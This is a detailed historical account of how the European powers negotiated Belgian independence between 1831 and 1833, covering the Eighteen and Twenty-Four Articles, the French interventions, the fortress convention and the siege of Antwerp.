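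On 18 February, by contrast, William's ambassadors accepted all the articles of 20 and 27 January. A month earlier he had denied that the conference had any right to settle such matters, much as the Belgians were now doing. Talleyrand admits that the envoys got William's agreement only with difficulty and by threats, but the terms were close to those William had proposed.

The next day the envoys answered the Belgians in a long statement of principle, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. They began with the rule that treaties keep their force whatever changes take place inside a country. They argued that in 1814, when four of the powers had occupied the Belgian provinces and France had given them up, the powers had acquired the right to dispose of Belgium for the sake of the European balance, though not ownership of it. They had used that right to join Belgium to Holland. When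 the union broke down, they had the same right, and also the duty, to find another arrangement that served the same purpose.

From this they concluded that "Each nation has its particular rights; but Europe also has its right." They held that a new state entered an existing system of treaties and could no more alter them than an old state could escape its debts by changing its government. They dismissed postliminium because only independent states could claim it and Belgium had never been one. The Dutch cessions of 1795 did not help the Belgians either, because they were made to France.

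The powers concluded that the arrangements of 20 January were "fundamental and irrevocable" and that they would recognise Belgium only within those limits. Any king had to accept the arrangements without reservation and be acceptable to the neighbouring states. Other rulers could use whatever measures they thought necessary to restore their authority in lands the Belgians claimed, which in practice meant Luxembourg. The powers would treat a Belgian move into Dutch territory as a renewal of the war.

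This argument is strange as law, because the union of 1815 was also part of the treaties, and the powers had just dissolved it. If treaties survived every revolution, the union should have survived this one. The envoys fell back on their argument of 20 December, that the powers that had made the union could replace it. They were therefore defending their exclusive right to change treaties more than the sanctity of the treaties themselves. The Concert of Europe usually worked this way, but the envoys were now stating the practice as a principle, which left a small nation no way to win its case except by persuading the five powers. However, the Belgians were claiming land that the Dutch king and the German Confederation would have fought for, and a right of every new state to set its own borders would hardly have made Europe safer in 1831.

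Talleyrand signed, although Sébastiani had told him to sign nothing more without consulting Paris. His excuse was that the order had arrived on 22 February, but by his own account he had received a similar order on the 15th and promised to obey it.

The conference never sent the protocol to the Belgian government, which could read it in a French newspaper, *Le Temps*. In a dispatch considered by the conference on 17 March, Sébastiani accepted the frontier as fair but protested against any principle that would justify armed intervention inside other states. France could not easily accept that Europe had a general right to intervene in revolutions, because its own king had come to the throne through one.

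### Leopold and the Eighteen Articles

In mid-March Louis Philippe replaced his ministry with one under Casimir Périer, who wanted peace and good relations with Britain. France formally accepted the January terms in April, but Périer's government still wanted the Belgian fortresses destroyed. Palmerston first said the Belgians should decide this, then proposed dismantling some of the fortresses if the other powers agreed. On 17 April Britain and the three Eastern courts dealt with the fortresses in a separate protocol, without France.

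The new Belgian foreign minister, Joseph Lebeau, now backed Leopold, who had given up the Greek throne the year before. Leopold had close ties to the British royal family but did not count as a member of any of the five dynasties under Palmerston's rule. He could become acceptable to France by marrying one of Louis Philippe's daughters, which Fuehr notes he was already considering. Talleyrand later claimed that Leopold had been his candidate all along, but in his dispatches from January and February he mostly promoted the prince of Naples.

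Leopold would not accept the crown unless the Belgians accepted the Bases of Separation, which they refused to do. Ponsonby tried to persuade them and failed. Palmerston told Ponsonby to let Lebeau know that William, furious at the Belgians, had suggested to France that they partition Belgium between them. Palmerston had no reason to think France would agree, but the story was a useful warning to the Belgians.

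To break the deadlock, Palmerston and Leopold worked out new terms with two Belgian representatives, Paul Devaux and Jean-Baptiste Nothomb, without involving William or the Eastern courts. Their talks included a seven-hour session at Marlborough House. The Belgian Congress elected Leopold on 4 June, and the conference adopted the new text, the Eighteen Articles, on 26 June.

| | Bases of Separation, January | Eighteen Articles, June |
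|---|---|---|
| Border | Holland keeps what the republic owned in 1790; the five powers arrange exchanges of enclaves | The same rule, but Holland and Belgium arrange exchanges by agreement, and Maastricht is open to question |
| Luxembourg | Outside Belgium | Left to separate talks, with the existing situation unchanged until then |
| Debt | About half to Belgium | Each country takes back its debts from before the union; they share the later ones |
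| Neutrality | Perpetual and guaranteed | The same, with a right of self-defence and a promise not to interfere in Belgium's internal government |
| Accepted by | William | The Belgians |

The Belgians had gained a good deal, though the border looks almost unchanged. Under the January text, the five powers would have drawn the final line. Under the new articles, nobody could make the Belgians give up an enclave, so they could bargain with those they had inside Holland. They could also dispute the Dutch claim to Maastricht, because the republic had not been the only authority there in 1790. The articles only postponed the question of Luxembourg, which is the point accounts most often get wrong. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* describes them as bringing it under Belgium. The delay suited the Belgians, who were running most of the grand duchy outside its fortress. Their plainest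 gain was on debt, because the articles returned the old Dutch debt to the Dutch.

William refused for the same reasons. He would lose money and perhaps Maastricht, and his title to Luxembourg was now a matter for negotiation. He also had a strong complaint about procedure, because in February he had accepted terms that the conference called irrevocable, and four months later it replaced them to please the side that had rejected them. His ambassador, Zuylen van Nyevelt, protested at once.

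The three Eastern courts also disliked the new text, which they thought unfair to William, but they signed it partly to keep the five powers together. The Austrian envoys told Metternich in a report on 27 June that they had gone along with it to avoid a split at such a serious moment. They had obtained what reservations they could on Luxembourg, which the Belgians had made an absolute condition.

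Both texts failed because each side believed it could do better by waiting, and the conference had given each grounds to think so. The Belgians had refused the January terms and received better ones, which taught William that he could gain by refusing too. Changing the terms may still have been worthwhile. Otherwise Leopold would not have come, and a Belgium without a king would have remained open to French intrigue, another attempt by the Prince of Orange, or partition.

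Leopold accepted the crown on 26 June, and the Belgians then accepted the articles. On 21 July he swore the oath to a constitution that the Congress had written while the powers argued over Belgium's borders. Six days later Joseph Hume, a member of the House of Commons, asked to see all the protocols on Belgium. According to Hansard, Palmerston refused, saying that the matter was not far enough advanced and that it was not yet settled "that war would not take place between Holland and Belgium".

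## Belgium, August to December 1831: a Dutch invasion and a French army

On 2 August 1831 a Dutch army under the Prince of Orange invaded Belgium, starting the war that Palmerston would not rule out on 27 July.

King William had hinted at an invasion in his July reply to the Eighteen Articles, in which his foreign minister, Verstolk, wrote that the king might have to seek fair terms of separation by force. On 25 July the envoys in London noted that William's refusal did not release them from their promise to prevent any renewal of the fighting. They invited both sides to negotiate a final treaty but did not say how they would keep that promise.

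The next Dutch letter reached Palmerston at midday on 3 August, and he did not open it until the envoys met the following day. In it, the Dutch government said that King William might have to resort to his own means, and argued that the powers' representatives at The Hague had once recognised his right to resume hostilities. The army was already moving when the letter was sent, according to Corin's *Intervention and non-intervention* (1975), a thesis based on British ministers' private papers. The opposition in Parliament later claimed that William had given notice, and asked Palmerston why he had kept the letter unopened in his pocket. Talleyrand dates the invasion to 5 August, which must be wrong, since London had heard of it by the afternoon of the 3rd.

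Talleyrand thought that William hoped to start a general war and recover Belgium in the confusion. Verstolk's July letter suggests a narrower aim of getting better terms of separation. William may have wanted both, but no great power had promised him help. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* describes the attack as partly a bid for Austrian support, which William did not get.

The Dutch quickly beat the poorly equipped Belgian army in the Ten Days' Campaign. They never reached Brussels, so *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* is wrong to say that they retook almost everything they had lost in 1830. By 11 August the British government had a letter from Verstolk saying that the Dutch army had been ordered home. A French army was approaching, and Sir Robert Adair, a British diplomat in Belgium, had also advised William to stop. The Prince of Orange was slow to obey and was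 rude to Adair and another British mediator. The Dutch also broke dykes and flooded Belgian land.

### A French army with the conference's approval

Leopold had been king for twelve days when the Dutch attacked. He appealed to both France and Britain for military help. Louis Philippe agreed on 4 August and sent two of his sons with about 50,000 men under Marshal Gérard. British ministers had decided over dinner on the 3rd to send a squadron to the Downs, an anchorage off the coast of Kent. Its commander was Codrington, who had commanded the allied fleet at Navarino, and the ministers chose not to tell him its purpose.

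The French government did not consult the conference. Talleyrand had heard nothing from Paris for twelve days, and Grey learned of the French march from the newspapers on 6 August. Palmerston was angry, but he thought it wiser to gain "a hold over the future proceedings of the French troops" than to quarrel about the past.

In a protocol dated 6 August, the envoys condemned the Dutch for breaking the armistice and approved the use of a French army in Belgium for a limited time. A British squadron would protect the Belgian coast. The French army would be subject to the conference's decisions, and French ministers assured the other four powers verbally that it would go home once the Dutch had withdrawn. The most sensitive place was Maastricht, which the Dutch still held. Talleyrand warned Paris that French operations in that direction could cause serious complications.

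He needed fourteen hours of discussion over two days to get this agreed, and the Russian envoys resisted most. Bülow and Wessenberg, the Prussian and Austrian envoys, were more helpful. They told Palmerston that peace depended on a friendly understanding with France about its troops.

Palmerston also had to persuade his own cabinet. At an emergency meeting on 6 August, the Duke of Richmond suggested dissolving the conference and leaving the Dutch and Belgians to fight it out. Others suspected that Leopold had bought French help with promises about the fortresses or Luxembourg. Lord Durham complained to Grey, who was away, that every minister present "thought himself at liberty to discuss the whole state of Europe". Grey then objected to placing the British fleet under the conference in return for a similar French promise. He wrote that Talleyrand's government might disown the promise and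 that Britain could not rely on a majority of the envoys. His colleagues changed the text to meet this objection.

Corin describes the protocol as acceptance of a fait accompli. France had indeed decided to intervene before the envoys acted, but its army probably entered Belgium a few days afterwards. On 9 August Madame Adélaïde, Louis Philippe's sister, wrote that she hoped it was entering at that moment. She was furious with Leopold, who had asked for help and then hesitated, citing an article of the new Belgian constitution.

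Their approval was partly a fiction, and the opposition in Parliament treated it as one. Palmerston could only reply that nobody could have agreed in advance on an unforeseen event. But the approval was useful. In 1830 France had threatened war if a Prussian army entered the Low Countries. Now a French army was marching in, and Prussia had signed a document accepting this as a measure on behalf of all five powers.

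### What France wanted before it would leave

The two French princes rode into Brussels on 12 August to cheers. One was the Duc de Nemours, whom the Belgians had elected king in February. The day before, the townspeople had been very afraid of the Dutch, and a local nobleman, the Comte d'Arschot, had calmed them by ordering a dinner for the princes and announcing that they were about to arrive.

By then the Dutch had orders to retreat, so the French army had no further military task. Grey had asked Talleyrand on the 11th to urge Louis Philippe to recall it as soon as he had official word of those orders. But the French government wanted a visible gain from the expedition, and its demands grew.

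Talleyrand had suggested on 10 August that the French troops demolish the border fortresses on their way home. On the 13th Adélaïde told him that demolition was no longer enough, that France needed compensation to satisfy its pride, and that his position as ambassador depended on obtaining it. According to *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, Sébastiani asked Leopold to give up territory and, when he refused, to have the fortresses destroyed before the French left. Talleyrand meanwhile told Bülow in private that partitioning Belgium might be the best solution, although he had opposed partition in January and France had promised that month not to gain any land.

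On 14 August Sébastiani offered a partial withdrawal. Once the Dutch had gone, 20,000 men would return to France and 30,000 would fall back to Nivelles, south of Brussels. Talleyrand reported that this impressed nobody in London, because 30,000 men could conquer all of Belgium if they faced only Belgians. He proposed instead that Gérard take Leopold a secret convention making the withdrawal conditional on some concession, and get him to sign it within two hours. Talleyrand thought the other powers would then have to put up with it.

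Palmerston replied to the French that they had given their word. He wrote to Lord Granville, the British ambassador in Paris, that the conference had adopted the French march as a joint measure only because French ministers had promised that the troops would leave. Grey added that they must not stay "on any pretext whatever". On 16 August Palmerston told Granville that the French must leave Belgium "or we have a general war" within days.

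Palmerston had no cabinet authority for this. Lord Althorp, who led the government in the House of Commons, wrote that he would rather let France keep Belgium permanently than fight over it. When the cabinet met on 18 August, his colleagues apparently made Palmerston soften his tone. In that day's protocol the envoys asked France to withdraw but set no date, on the pretext that they had no official news of the Dutch retreat.

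Later in August the envoys imposed a six-week armistice for the two sides to conclude a treaty, and declared that Belgium, thus protected, no longer needed French troops. Louis Philippe wrote to Talleyrand on the 27th that he would not consider himself bound by this "singular protocol" unless the powers modified it. The Dutch had more than 100,000 men near the border, he said, and the Belgians had nothing to stop them. If the armistice ran out without a treaty, Leopold could lose his throne in a second invasion.

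He had a point, since the Belgian army had just collapsed within days. But his ministers were also using the troops to bargain. They had sent an envoy, La Tour Maubourg, to Brussels with a list of fortresses to demolish, and Palmerston feared that Leopold would agree in return for keeping some French soldiers to strengthen the Belgian army.

Palmerston seems to have been satisfied with French promises by 26 August, and the Eastern courts then became more impatient than Britain. Prussia insisted on an immediate protocol requiring the remaining French troops to leave. Grey thought Britain had every right to demand this but preferred to wait. He suspected that some of the Eastern envoys would welcome a war, and told Palmerston to warn them that Britain would fight only at sea and would pay no subsidies. The Russians were about to take Warsaw, so the tsar would soon have troops to spare. Palmerston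 talked the three envoys out of the protocol with great difficulty. On 15 September the conference recorded that France was voluntarily withdrawing the troops that had stayed at Leopold's request.

### Threats and promises

British threats clearly influenced the French withdrawal, but they do not fully explain it. Talleyrand told Adélaïde on 17 August that Grey's whole cabinet considered peace to be at risk, not knowing how divided its members were. But France had offered to send 20,000 men home two days before Palmerston's sharpest letter, and the last troops left a month after the letter, when Britain was holding the other powers back. Talleyrand also feared that if the French stayed, Grey would fall and be replaced by Tories hostile to everything the conference had done.

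The August agreement gave both sides a common test for when the French army should leave. Louis Philippe wrote that he had sent the army to defend the conference's work and had promised to recall it once the Belgians were no longer at the mercy of the Dutch. He argued that they still were, not that France had a right to stay. Palmerston argued that the army had completed its task. They could settle that disagreement in stages, with an armistice and a partial withdrawal, and France could leave without seeming to obey a British ultimatum. A threat alone would have made leaving more humiliating for the French government, which was already afraid of its own public.

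The promise would probably not have been enough without the danger of war. Within a week of the August protocol, French ministers were looking for compensation, despite both it and the January declaration. Rendall argues that in this period the balance of power held France back more than it did Russia or Prussia, though France also restrained itself. August 1831 fits that view fairly well. The conference helped by defining what France had to do to avoid a war and by making it easier for France to do it.

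It had much less effect on William. For nine months the envoys had promised to prevent a renewal of the fighting, and he attacked anyway. He gained by the attack, because the powers then replaced the Eighteen Articles with terms that suited him better.

### The fortress convention

The fortresses remained in dispute after the troops had gone. The April protocol had accepted in principle that some would be demolished, and Corin thinks Talleyrand helped to draft it, although France was excluded. On 23 July Louis Philippe embarrassed the British government by announcing that all the fortresses would be demolished. Wellington, who regarded them almost as his own property, pressed Grey to keep at least half.

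The British cabinet insisted that only the four powers that had helped pay for the fortresses could decide their future. Leopold had unofficially offered to demolish all of them if France guaranteed the Eighteen Articles, but France formally gave up that offer. In October Leopold sent General Goblet to London to negotiate with the four powers. They secretly agreed on a list on 15 November and signed a convention with Belgium on 14 December for the demolition of Menin, Ath, Mons, Philippeville and Marienburg. The stated reason, in the text quoted in *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, was that independence and neutrality had changed Belgium's military position and means of defence, so some fortresses would now be a useless expense.

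Palmerston had hoped to get the Belgian ratification before France learned the terms. But Lord Holland, a cabinet minister and an old friend of France, told Talleyrand about the convention and then asked Palmerston whether Tournai was on the demolition list. On Wellington's advice, the four powers had left Tournai and Charleroi off it, although La Tour Maubourg had wanted both demolished.

The French government was angry and threatened to withdraw its approval of the treaty it had signed with Belgium and the other powers on 15 November. It said that Leopold had promised on 8 September to demolish Tournai. It also objected to the demolition of Philippeville and Marienburg, which had been French until 1815. This was inconsistent with its earlier demand that every fortress be destroyed, and Palmerston concluded that France hoped to get the two towns back with their walls intact. Lord Holland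 thought both governments were worrying about appearances. He wrote that the French feared their public and that British ministers had chosen the list of fortresses to demolish out of a similar dread of Wellington.

Sébastiani then turned to attacking the procedure. He said four powers had settled a question on France's border without France, as the wartime allies used to do. This turned Grey against him. Grey had found the quarrel over individual fortresses ridiculous and had wanted to reconsider the list, but he would not accept that France had a right to take part. The cabinet approved ratification on 27 December, though several ministers would not have gone to war over it. Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, had declared that he could not belong to a government that fought an offensive war, least of all for fortresses in Belgium.

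Leopold asked for a delay over Philippeville and Marienburg, but the four powers did not change the list. They answered Sébastiani's complaint about status with a declaration drafted by the Belgian envoy, Sylvain Van de Weyer. In it they said that the convention was consistent with the guarantees already given to Belgium, and that all five powers had equal standing towards Belgium. France accepted this and did not carry out its threat to abandon the November treaty.

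## Belgium, October 1831 to May 1833: a disputed treaty and the siege of Antwerp

The Dutch invasion of August 1831 showed that the Belgians could not defend the terms they had accepted in July. In September the Russian army took Warsaw, which left the tsar freer to take a firm line in London, and the Eastern courts encouraged William to stand by his demands. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* adds that British opinion was turning against the Belgians. The envoys abandoned the Eighteen Articles and looked for a compromise between them and the January terms.

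On 15 October they sent both governments the Twenty-Four Articles. A report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives quotes their explanation that Europe had waited a year in vain while each side in turn rejected what the other accepted, so they had followed "the rules of equity alone". Each side lost something an earlier text had given it.

### Land, debt and the Scheldt

| | Eighteen Articles, June | Twenty-Four Articles, October |
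|---|---|---|
| Limburg | The Dutch keep what the republic owned in 1790; Maastricht is open to question | The Dutch get Maastricht, everything east of the Meuse and some land in the north-west |
| Luxembourg | Left to later talks | The west goes to Belgium; William keeps the east, with the fortress |
| Debt | A rule for dividing it, with no figure | Belgium pays 8.4 million florins a year |
| Scheldt | The general river rules of 1815 | The same rules, with joint supervision below Antwerp |

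The Belgians lost the most. In June they had hoped to contest Maastricht and to bargain with their enclaves inside Holland. Now William kept the town, with a belt of land 1,200 toises (about 2.3 kilometres) deep around it on the left bank of the Meuse. The Belgians also had to hand over eastern Luxembourg, which they had been governing except for the fortress, and the part of Limburg beyond the Meuse.

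William also lost land in Luxembourg, where the new line ran from the French border to the Prussian one and put the town of Arlon and everything west of it in Belgium. His ambassadors complained that this was the greater part of the grand duchy. The land in Limburg was his compensation, and he could hold it as Grand Duke or join it to Holland, but he had to settle that with the German Confederation and his Nassau relatives, who had inheritance rights in Luxembourg.

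In the text printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 8.4 million florins (roughly £700,000) was one year's interest on the debt, so the debt itself was many times larger. An English newspaper report reproduced in *Belgium secedes from the Netherlands* (2020) mistakenly gave 8.4 million florins as the whole debt. The Dutch had also been paying the interest for both countries since November 1830, and Belgium was to refund its share for fourteen months, another 9.8 million florins, in three instalments by July 1832.

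In return, the Belgians got detailed trading rights. Commissioners from both countries would supervise the pilots, buoys and channels of the Scheldt below Antwerp, and Dutch and Belgian ships would pay the same pilotage dues. Belgian ships could reach the Rhine through Dutch inland waters at moderate tolls. Goods could pass freely through Maastricht and Sittard on their way to Germany, and if Belgium built a new road or canal to the Meuse, it could extend the route across Dutch territory to the German border at its own expense. Palmerston took the credit for these rights. He said he had fought the three Eastern courts for them while Talleyrand, whose government had told him to sign nothing without consulting Paris, sat "literally silent".

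### A treaty with one side

Leopold considered abdicating. He had become king on the basis of the June terms, which, according to a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, had been state law since the Congress adopted them on 9 July. Palmerston warned him that if he left he would be Europe's "lost man for ever". The Belgian parliament authorised him to sign the treaty, which his foreign minister, de Muelenaere, described as "yielding to the force of necessity".

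Leopold's envoy in London, Van de Weyer, first asked for changes on the borders, the debt and navigation. The five powers replied that they no longer had the power to make a single change to the articles, in substance or wording. They told the Dutch much the same. Palmerston persuaded Van de Weyer that accepting the articles would at least bring Leopold formal recognition, which the Eastern courts had not yet given him. On 14 November Van de Weyer asked the conference to turn the articles into a treaty so that his king could take his place among recognised governments. The five powers signed one with him the next day.

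The treaty repeated the Twenty-Four Articles and added three more. In article 25, the five powers guaranteed to Leopold that all the preceding terms would be carried out. The guarantee covered concessions that only William could make, and he had not agreed to them.

The Eastern courts had doubts, but they feared that Britain and France would otherwise settle the matter alone. On 9 November Esterházy, the Austrian ambassador, reported that his Prussian and Russian colleagues had already warned their governments that they might have to sign without waiting for the Dutch. Palmerston was delighted and wrote that Belgium was now out of all danger and that "the sulky silence of the Dutch King" mattered only to the King.

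This was far too optimistic, since Dutch troops still held the citadel of Antwerp and the treaty gave no date for their departure. Under article 24, each side would evacuate the other's territory within about two weeks, but only after the Dutch and the Belgians had ratified a treaty with each other. William could therefore keep his garrison in Belgium's main port by not signing. He was also unwilling to prolong the truce. Palmerston sent word to The Hague that the first Dutchman to cross the frontier would "cost Amsterdam and Rotterdam pretty dearly".

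### William's objections

On 14 December William's ambassadors sent the conference a formal protest and a memorandum on each article, which the Belgian Chamber of Representatives printed a month later. They wrote that no independent state had ever let another government share control of pilotage on its own rivers, or made the dues its own subjects paid depend on a neighbour's consent. They also objected to a foreign road across Dutch soil and to unrestricted trade through Maastricht, one of the country's chief fortresses. They pointed out that Belgium would share in any surplus when commissioners wound up the united kingdom's sinking fund, the Syndicat d'Amortissement, but could not be charged for a loss.

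The ambassadors also objected that the envoys had treated the land in Limburg as a gain for Holland. William ruled Luxembourg under a separate crown, much as the British king ruled Hanover, and the ambassadors said that crediting Holland with a bargain about Luxembourg was like holding England responsible for a treaty made by the Hanoverian government. William was willing to exchange part or even all of the grand duchy for land of equal size and population next to Holland, but he wanted separate talks about it and said he needed the consent of the Confederation and his relatives.

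They also complained about procedure, with some justification. In 1818 the powers had promised that a state could take part in meetings about its affairs. The conference now argued that this rule did not specify how a state should take part, and that written submissions were enough. William's ambassadors replied that they could not comment in writing on proposals they had not been told about, and that several of the trade and finance clauses had first appeared in the finished text.

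William could less convincingly present himself as a victim after August 1831. In a further note of 30 January 1832, printed in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Réponse à la Note adressée aux P.P. de S.M. le Roi*, his ambassadors said that every obstacle would have ended in August if foreigners had not intervened to help the rebels. But they also offered to draft a treaty of their own. William was still negotiating, which gave the Eastern courts a reason to wait for him.

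### Ratification, with each court waiting for another

De Muelenaere told the Belgian chambers on 19 November that the treaty was already "final and irrevocable" and that ratification was a diplomatic formality. Governments had two months to ratify. They missed the deadline of 15 January, and the conference moved it to the end of the month. De Muelenaere reported to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that when the envoys met on 31 January, only France and Britain were ready to exchange ratifications with Belgium. The envoys left the protocol of the sitting open so that Austria, Prussia and Russia could add their ratifications later.

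| Power | Exchanged ratifications | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | 31 January 1832 | None |
| Prussia | 18 April 1832 | None in the ratification itself |
| Austria | 18 April 1832 | The German Confederation's rights over the cession or exchange of part of Luxembourg |
| Russia | 4 May 1832 | Changes to the articles on the Scheldt, the road to Germany and the debt, in a final Dutch–Belgian agreement |

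Frederick William had signed the Prussian ratification in Berlin on 7 January, before the first deadline, but his government held it back for more than three months. So Prussia's delay had little to do with the wording of the treaty. Metternich said that he depended on Prussia, the Prussian government referred to St Petersburg, and the tsar did not want to ratify until William agreed. The quarrel over the Belgian fortresses gave all three another excuse to delay. William hoped that Grey's government would fall over parliamentary reform and the Tories would return. This was a reasonable hope, since Wellington had attacked the treaty in the House of Lords.

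Palmerston tried to deal with each court separately. He sent a new ambassador, Frederick Lamb, to Vienna to offer Austria British support in Italy if Metternich ratified the treaty. Metternich seemed tempted, but then chose to wait for Prussia.

Nicholas was the hardest to persuade. He thought his envoys had exceeded their instructions by signing, and he wrote to The Hague that he would never allow ratification. Matuszewic defended the signature, arguing that Russia could not judge the Belgian question by absolutist principle alone, that William was unpredictable, and that good relations with Britain were worth keeping. Under pressure from his diplomats, the tsar sent Orlov, who had signed the peace of Adrianople for him, to The Hague in February 1832 to talk William round. William was willing to recognise Leopold as the lawful sovereign of Belgium but conceded nothing else. The mission had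 more effect on Nicholas, who could now say that he had done what he could for William and began to lose patience with him.

A British financial concession also helped win Russia's ratification. In 1815 Britain had agreed to take over part of Russia's debt to Dutch bankers, the Russian–Dutch loan, in return for Russian support for the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The payments were to stop if Belgium and Holland separated, so Russia stood to lose money by accepting Belgian independence. Palmerston reversed this incentive with a new convention under which Britain would keep paying as long as the tsar guaranteed that independence. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* says that the gesture greatly impressed Nicholas but did not by itself secure his ratification. This seems right, since he still waited for Orlov's report.

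On 5 April the British and French envoys pressed the Austrian, Prussian and Russian envoys to say whether they could ratify the treaty and, if not, why. The three answered that their governments had held back so that they could use all their influence at The Hague, that they had just made declarations there, and that new orders would arrive soon. The Austrians and Prussians exchanged their ratifications within a fortnight, and the Russians followed in May.

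All five powers had now ratified the treaty, but on different terms, and Russia's reservations covered the articles that William most disliked. The Spectator told its readers on 5 May that Leopold was now a free and independent sovereign, and wrongly said that the reservations concerned only Luxembourg. It correctly noted that the Dutch could still block the Scheldt, destroy Antwerp or flood Flanders.

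### A summer of proposals

Grey resigned in May, when the House of Lords obstructed his reform bill, but was back in office within days. William then offered to accept the exchange of land in Limburg and Luxembourg, but still refused to discuss the debt or the Scheldt. The Belgians answered that they could not negotiate while a Dutch garrison remained in Antwerp.

Palmerston decided that the river was the most important issue and called in Dutch and Belgian merchants to explain the trade to him. He first proposed that Belgian cargoes pay the Dutch one florin a ton, then replaced this with a fixed sum of 150,000 florins a year. Belgium would pay another 600,000 florins a year to use Dutch canals, rivers and roads. Since many Belgian goods went on to Germany, the Prussians joined the talks, and somebody suggested a railway from Belgium to the Rhineland. Palmerston insisted on opening the waterways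 and rejected the railway as a substitute. He also pressed William to publish the accounts of the Syndicat d'Amortissement, where the Belgians suspected the king of hiding money. The Dutch rejected or ignored all of this.

Talleyrand had gone back to Paris for a time, and his stand-in, Mareuil, was easier to work with. Palmerston, who had always suspected that Talleyrand did not want Belgium to become prosperous and independent, began to plan joint action with Mareuil.

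### Why the powers split over force

Early in June Palmerston had told the Eastern envoys that Britain meant to use force against William if necessary. He had little support at home. The public disliked the idea, and so did his own king, William IV, who did not want to side with France. Corin found that many of Grey's ministers were reluctant to threaten force abroad for another nation's freedom, and even more reluctant to do so for British strategic interests. Holland was also an old ally. As early as August 1831 Robert Peel, a leading Tory, had complained in the House of Commons that the government's only military preparations seemed aimed at Portugal and Holland, Britain's "two most ancient allies". Harte (2015) quotes the speech in *The Belgian Revolt in British politics, 1830-1834*.

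The Belgians wanted a French army. Palmerston preferred a joint naval blockade, which would keep French soldiers out of Belgium.

Metternich proposed financial penalties against the Dutch instead. An obvious method was to let Belgium withhold part of what it owed on the debt for as long as William held out. In September it looked as if all five powers might agree, and Ancillon, the new Prussian foreign minister, promised his support. Then Matuszewic came back from St Petersburg with orders from the tsar to approve nothing that would harm the Dutch king.

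Russia's refusal to support financial penalties did not help William, because they were the mildest measure available and the only one that might have kept Britain and France from acting alone. Palmerston felt betrayed and turned to France. On 11 October a new French ministry took office with the Duc de Broglie, a friend of Britain, as foreign minister. The British cabinet voted for intervention the same day.

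Britain and France signed a convention on 22 October. They called on William to withdraw his troops from Belgian territory by 12 November, and on Leopold to withdraw his from the places he had to give up by the same date. If William refused, they would detain Dutch ships and blockade the Dutch coast. If his soldiers were still in Belgium on 15 November, a French army could enter with Leopold's consent. It could only expel the Dutch from the citadel of Antwerp and its attached forts, and would then return to France.

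In August 1831 the French had marched first, and the envoys had then spent weeks trying to get them out. This time Britain had settled the army's task and departure before it crossed the border. The convention went further than the treaty of 1831, which let the garrison stay until the Dutch and the Belgians made peace. Britain and France were now enforcing the evacuation before any peace was made. They could appeal to their guarantee in article 25, but three of the five guarantors did not join them.

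Nicholas withdrew his envoys from the conference and left Prussia to look after Russian interests in the Belgian question. Grey blamed Matuszewic for the Russian declaration and told Esterházy it was important that the powers at least "appear to remain united".

### The siege of Antwerp

William did not withdraw. In November the British government banned trade with the Netherlands and detained Dutch ships in its ports, while British and French warships blockaded the coast. According to *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, the blockade cost Dutch merchants millions of pounds and also hurt British trade.

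On 15 November Marshal Gérard led a French army of about 70,000 men into Belgium. General Chassé held the citadel with about 5,000 men. He had bombarded the town in October 1830 and could have done so again, but he and Gérard kept the town out of the fighting. The French attacked from the open country, and Chassé did not fire on the houses behind him. Leopold had to keep his army out of the siege because the Dutch field army was nearby and a Belgian attack could have reopened the war.

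The French began digging trenches at the end of November and opened a heavy bombardment on 4 December. By the third week of the month the citadel was in ruins. Chassé surrendered on 23 December, though *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* gives the date as 22 December. Hundreds died on the two sides combined. The French took the garrison to France as prisoners, handed the citadel to the Belgians and went home, as the convention required. William refused to give up Lillo and Liefkenshoek, two forts further down the river, and the French did not attack them, so he could still interfere with ships bound for Antwerp.

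Prussia was the power most likely to turn the siege into a wider war. Bülow had sharply condemned the plan, and Prussian troops gathered near the Meuse to watch the French. At the end of October Ancillon asked Palmerston to accept a parallel Prussian operation in Limburg. The request had some logic, because the Belgians were occupying land there that the treaty gave to William. But without Russian envoys in London Prussia had no backing, and the proposal failed. Palmerston told the Prussians that Britain and France would take the citadel whatever the Eastern courts thought. He was sure that Prussia would not fight two great powers for the Netherlands.

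He was right, though he was taking a considerable risk. It was also hard for Prussia to intervene because in April it had ratified a treaty that put Antwerp in Belgium. It would have been fighting to keep a Dutch garrison on soil it had recognised as Belgian. The French army stayed away from Maastricht and the Prussian border and gave the Prussians no reason to move.

The fighting did not spread overseas either. Britain and France left the Dutch East Indies alone, although the islands were William's most valuable possession and he could hardly have defended them against the British navy. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* argues that the powers used their common diplomacy after 1815 to dampen colonial conflicts as well as European ones, and that the Dutch, British and French empires all held firm or grew after 1830. The calm in the Indies fits that argument. A simpler explanation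 is that Britain wanted the Dutch out of one fortress and would have gained nothing for Belgium by seizing Java. An attack there would also have strengthened William's case with Prussia and Russia.

### The convention of 21 May 1833

The loss of the citadel did not change William's mind about the treaty. The blockade continued into the new year, and the Austrian chargé d'affaires in London, Neumann, tried to find a compromise. He reported in January that Bülow was not free to act and that Prussia badly wanted negotiations to resume. William was still hoping for a change of government in London, and when none came, he returned to the talks.

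On 21 May 1833 the Dutch signed a convention with Britain and France. The two powers lifted the embargo and returned the ships they had detained, and France released Chassé's men. William promised not to renew hostilities against Belgium until a final treaty settled relations between the two countries. He also left the Scheldt open to shipping without new tolls, and opened the Meuse. Neither Belgium nor any of the Eastern courts signed.

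The convention did not recognise Leopold, set a border or make any arrangement for the debt, and William was worse off than if he had accepted what the conference offered in 1832. He had no garrison in Antwerp and received no dues from the river. The Belgians kept the parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that the treaty assigned to him and paid none of the 8.4 million florins a year.

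## Belgium, 1833–1839, and the later life of the guarantee

The ceasefire of May 1833 suited the Belgians better than any treaty the conference had offered them. Under a final peace, they would have had to give up the disputed land in Limburg and Luxembourg and pay a yearly share of the debt, so Leopold's government was in no hurry to settle. It could also blame the delay on William as long as he refused to sign.

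Belgium was also less isolated than before. According to *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, Leopold stayed in contact with Palmerston throughout these years, and Britain supported him in fortifying his border with Prussia, one of the five powers that had guaranteed his kingdom. Tsar Nicholas would not even receive Belgian consuls, but this did Belgium little harm.

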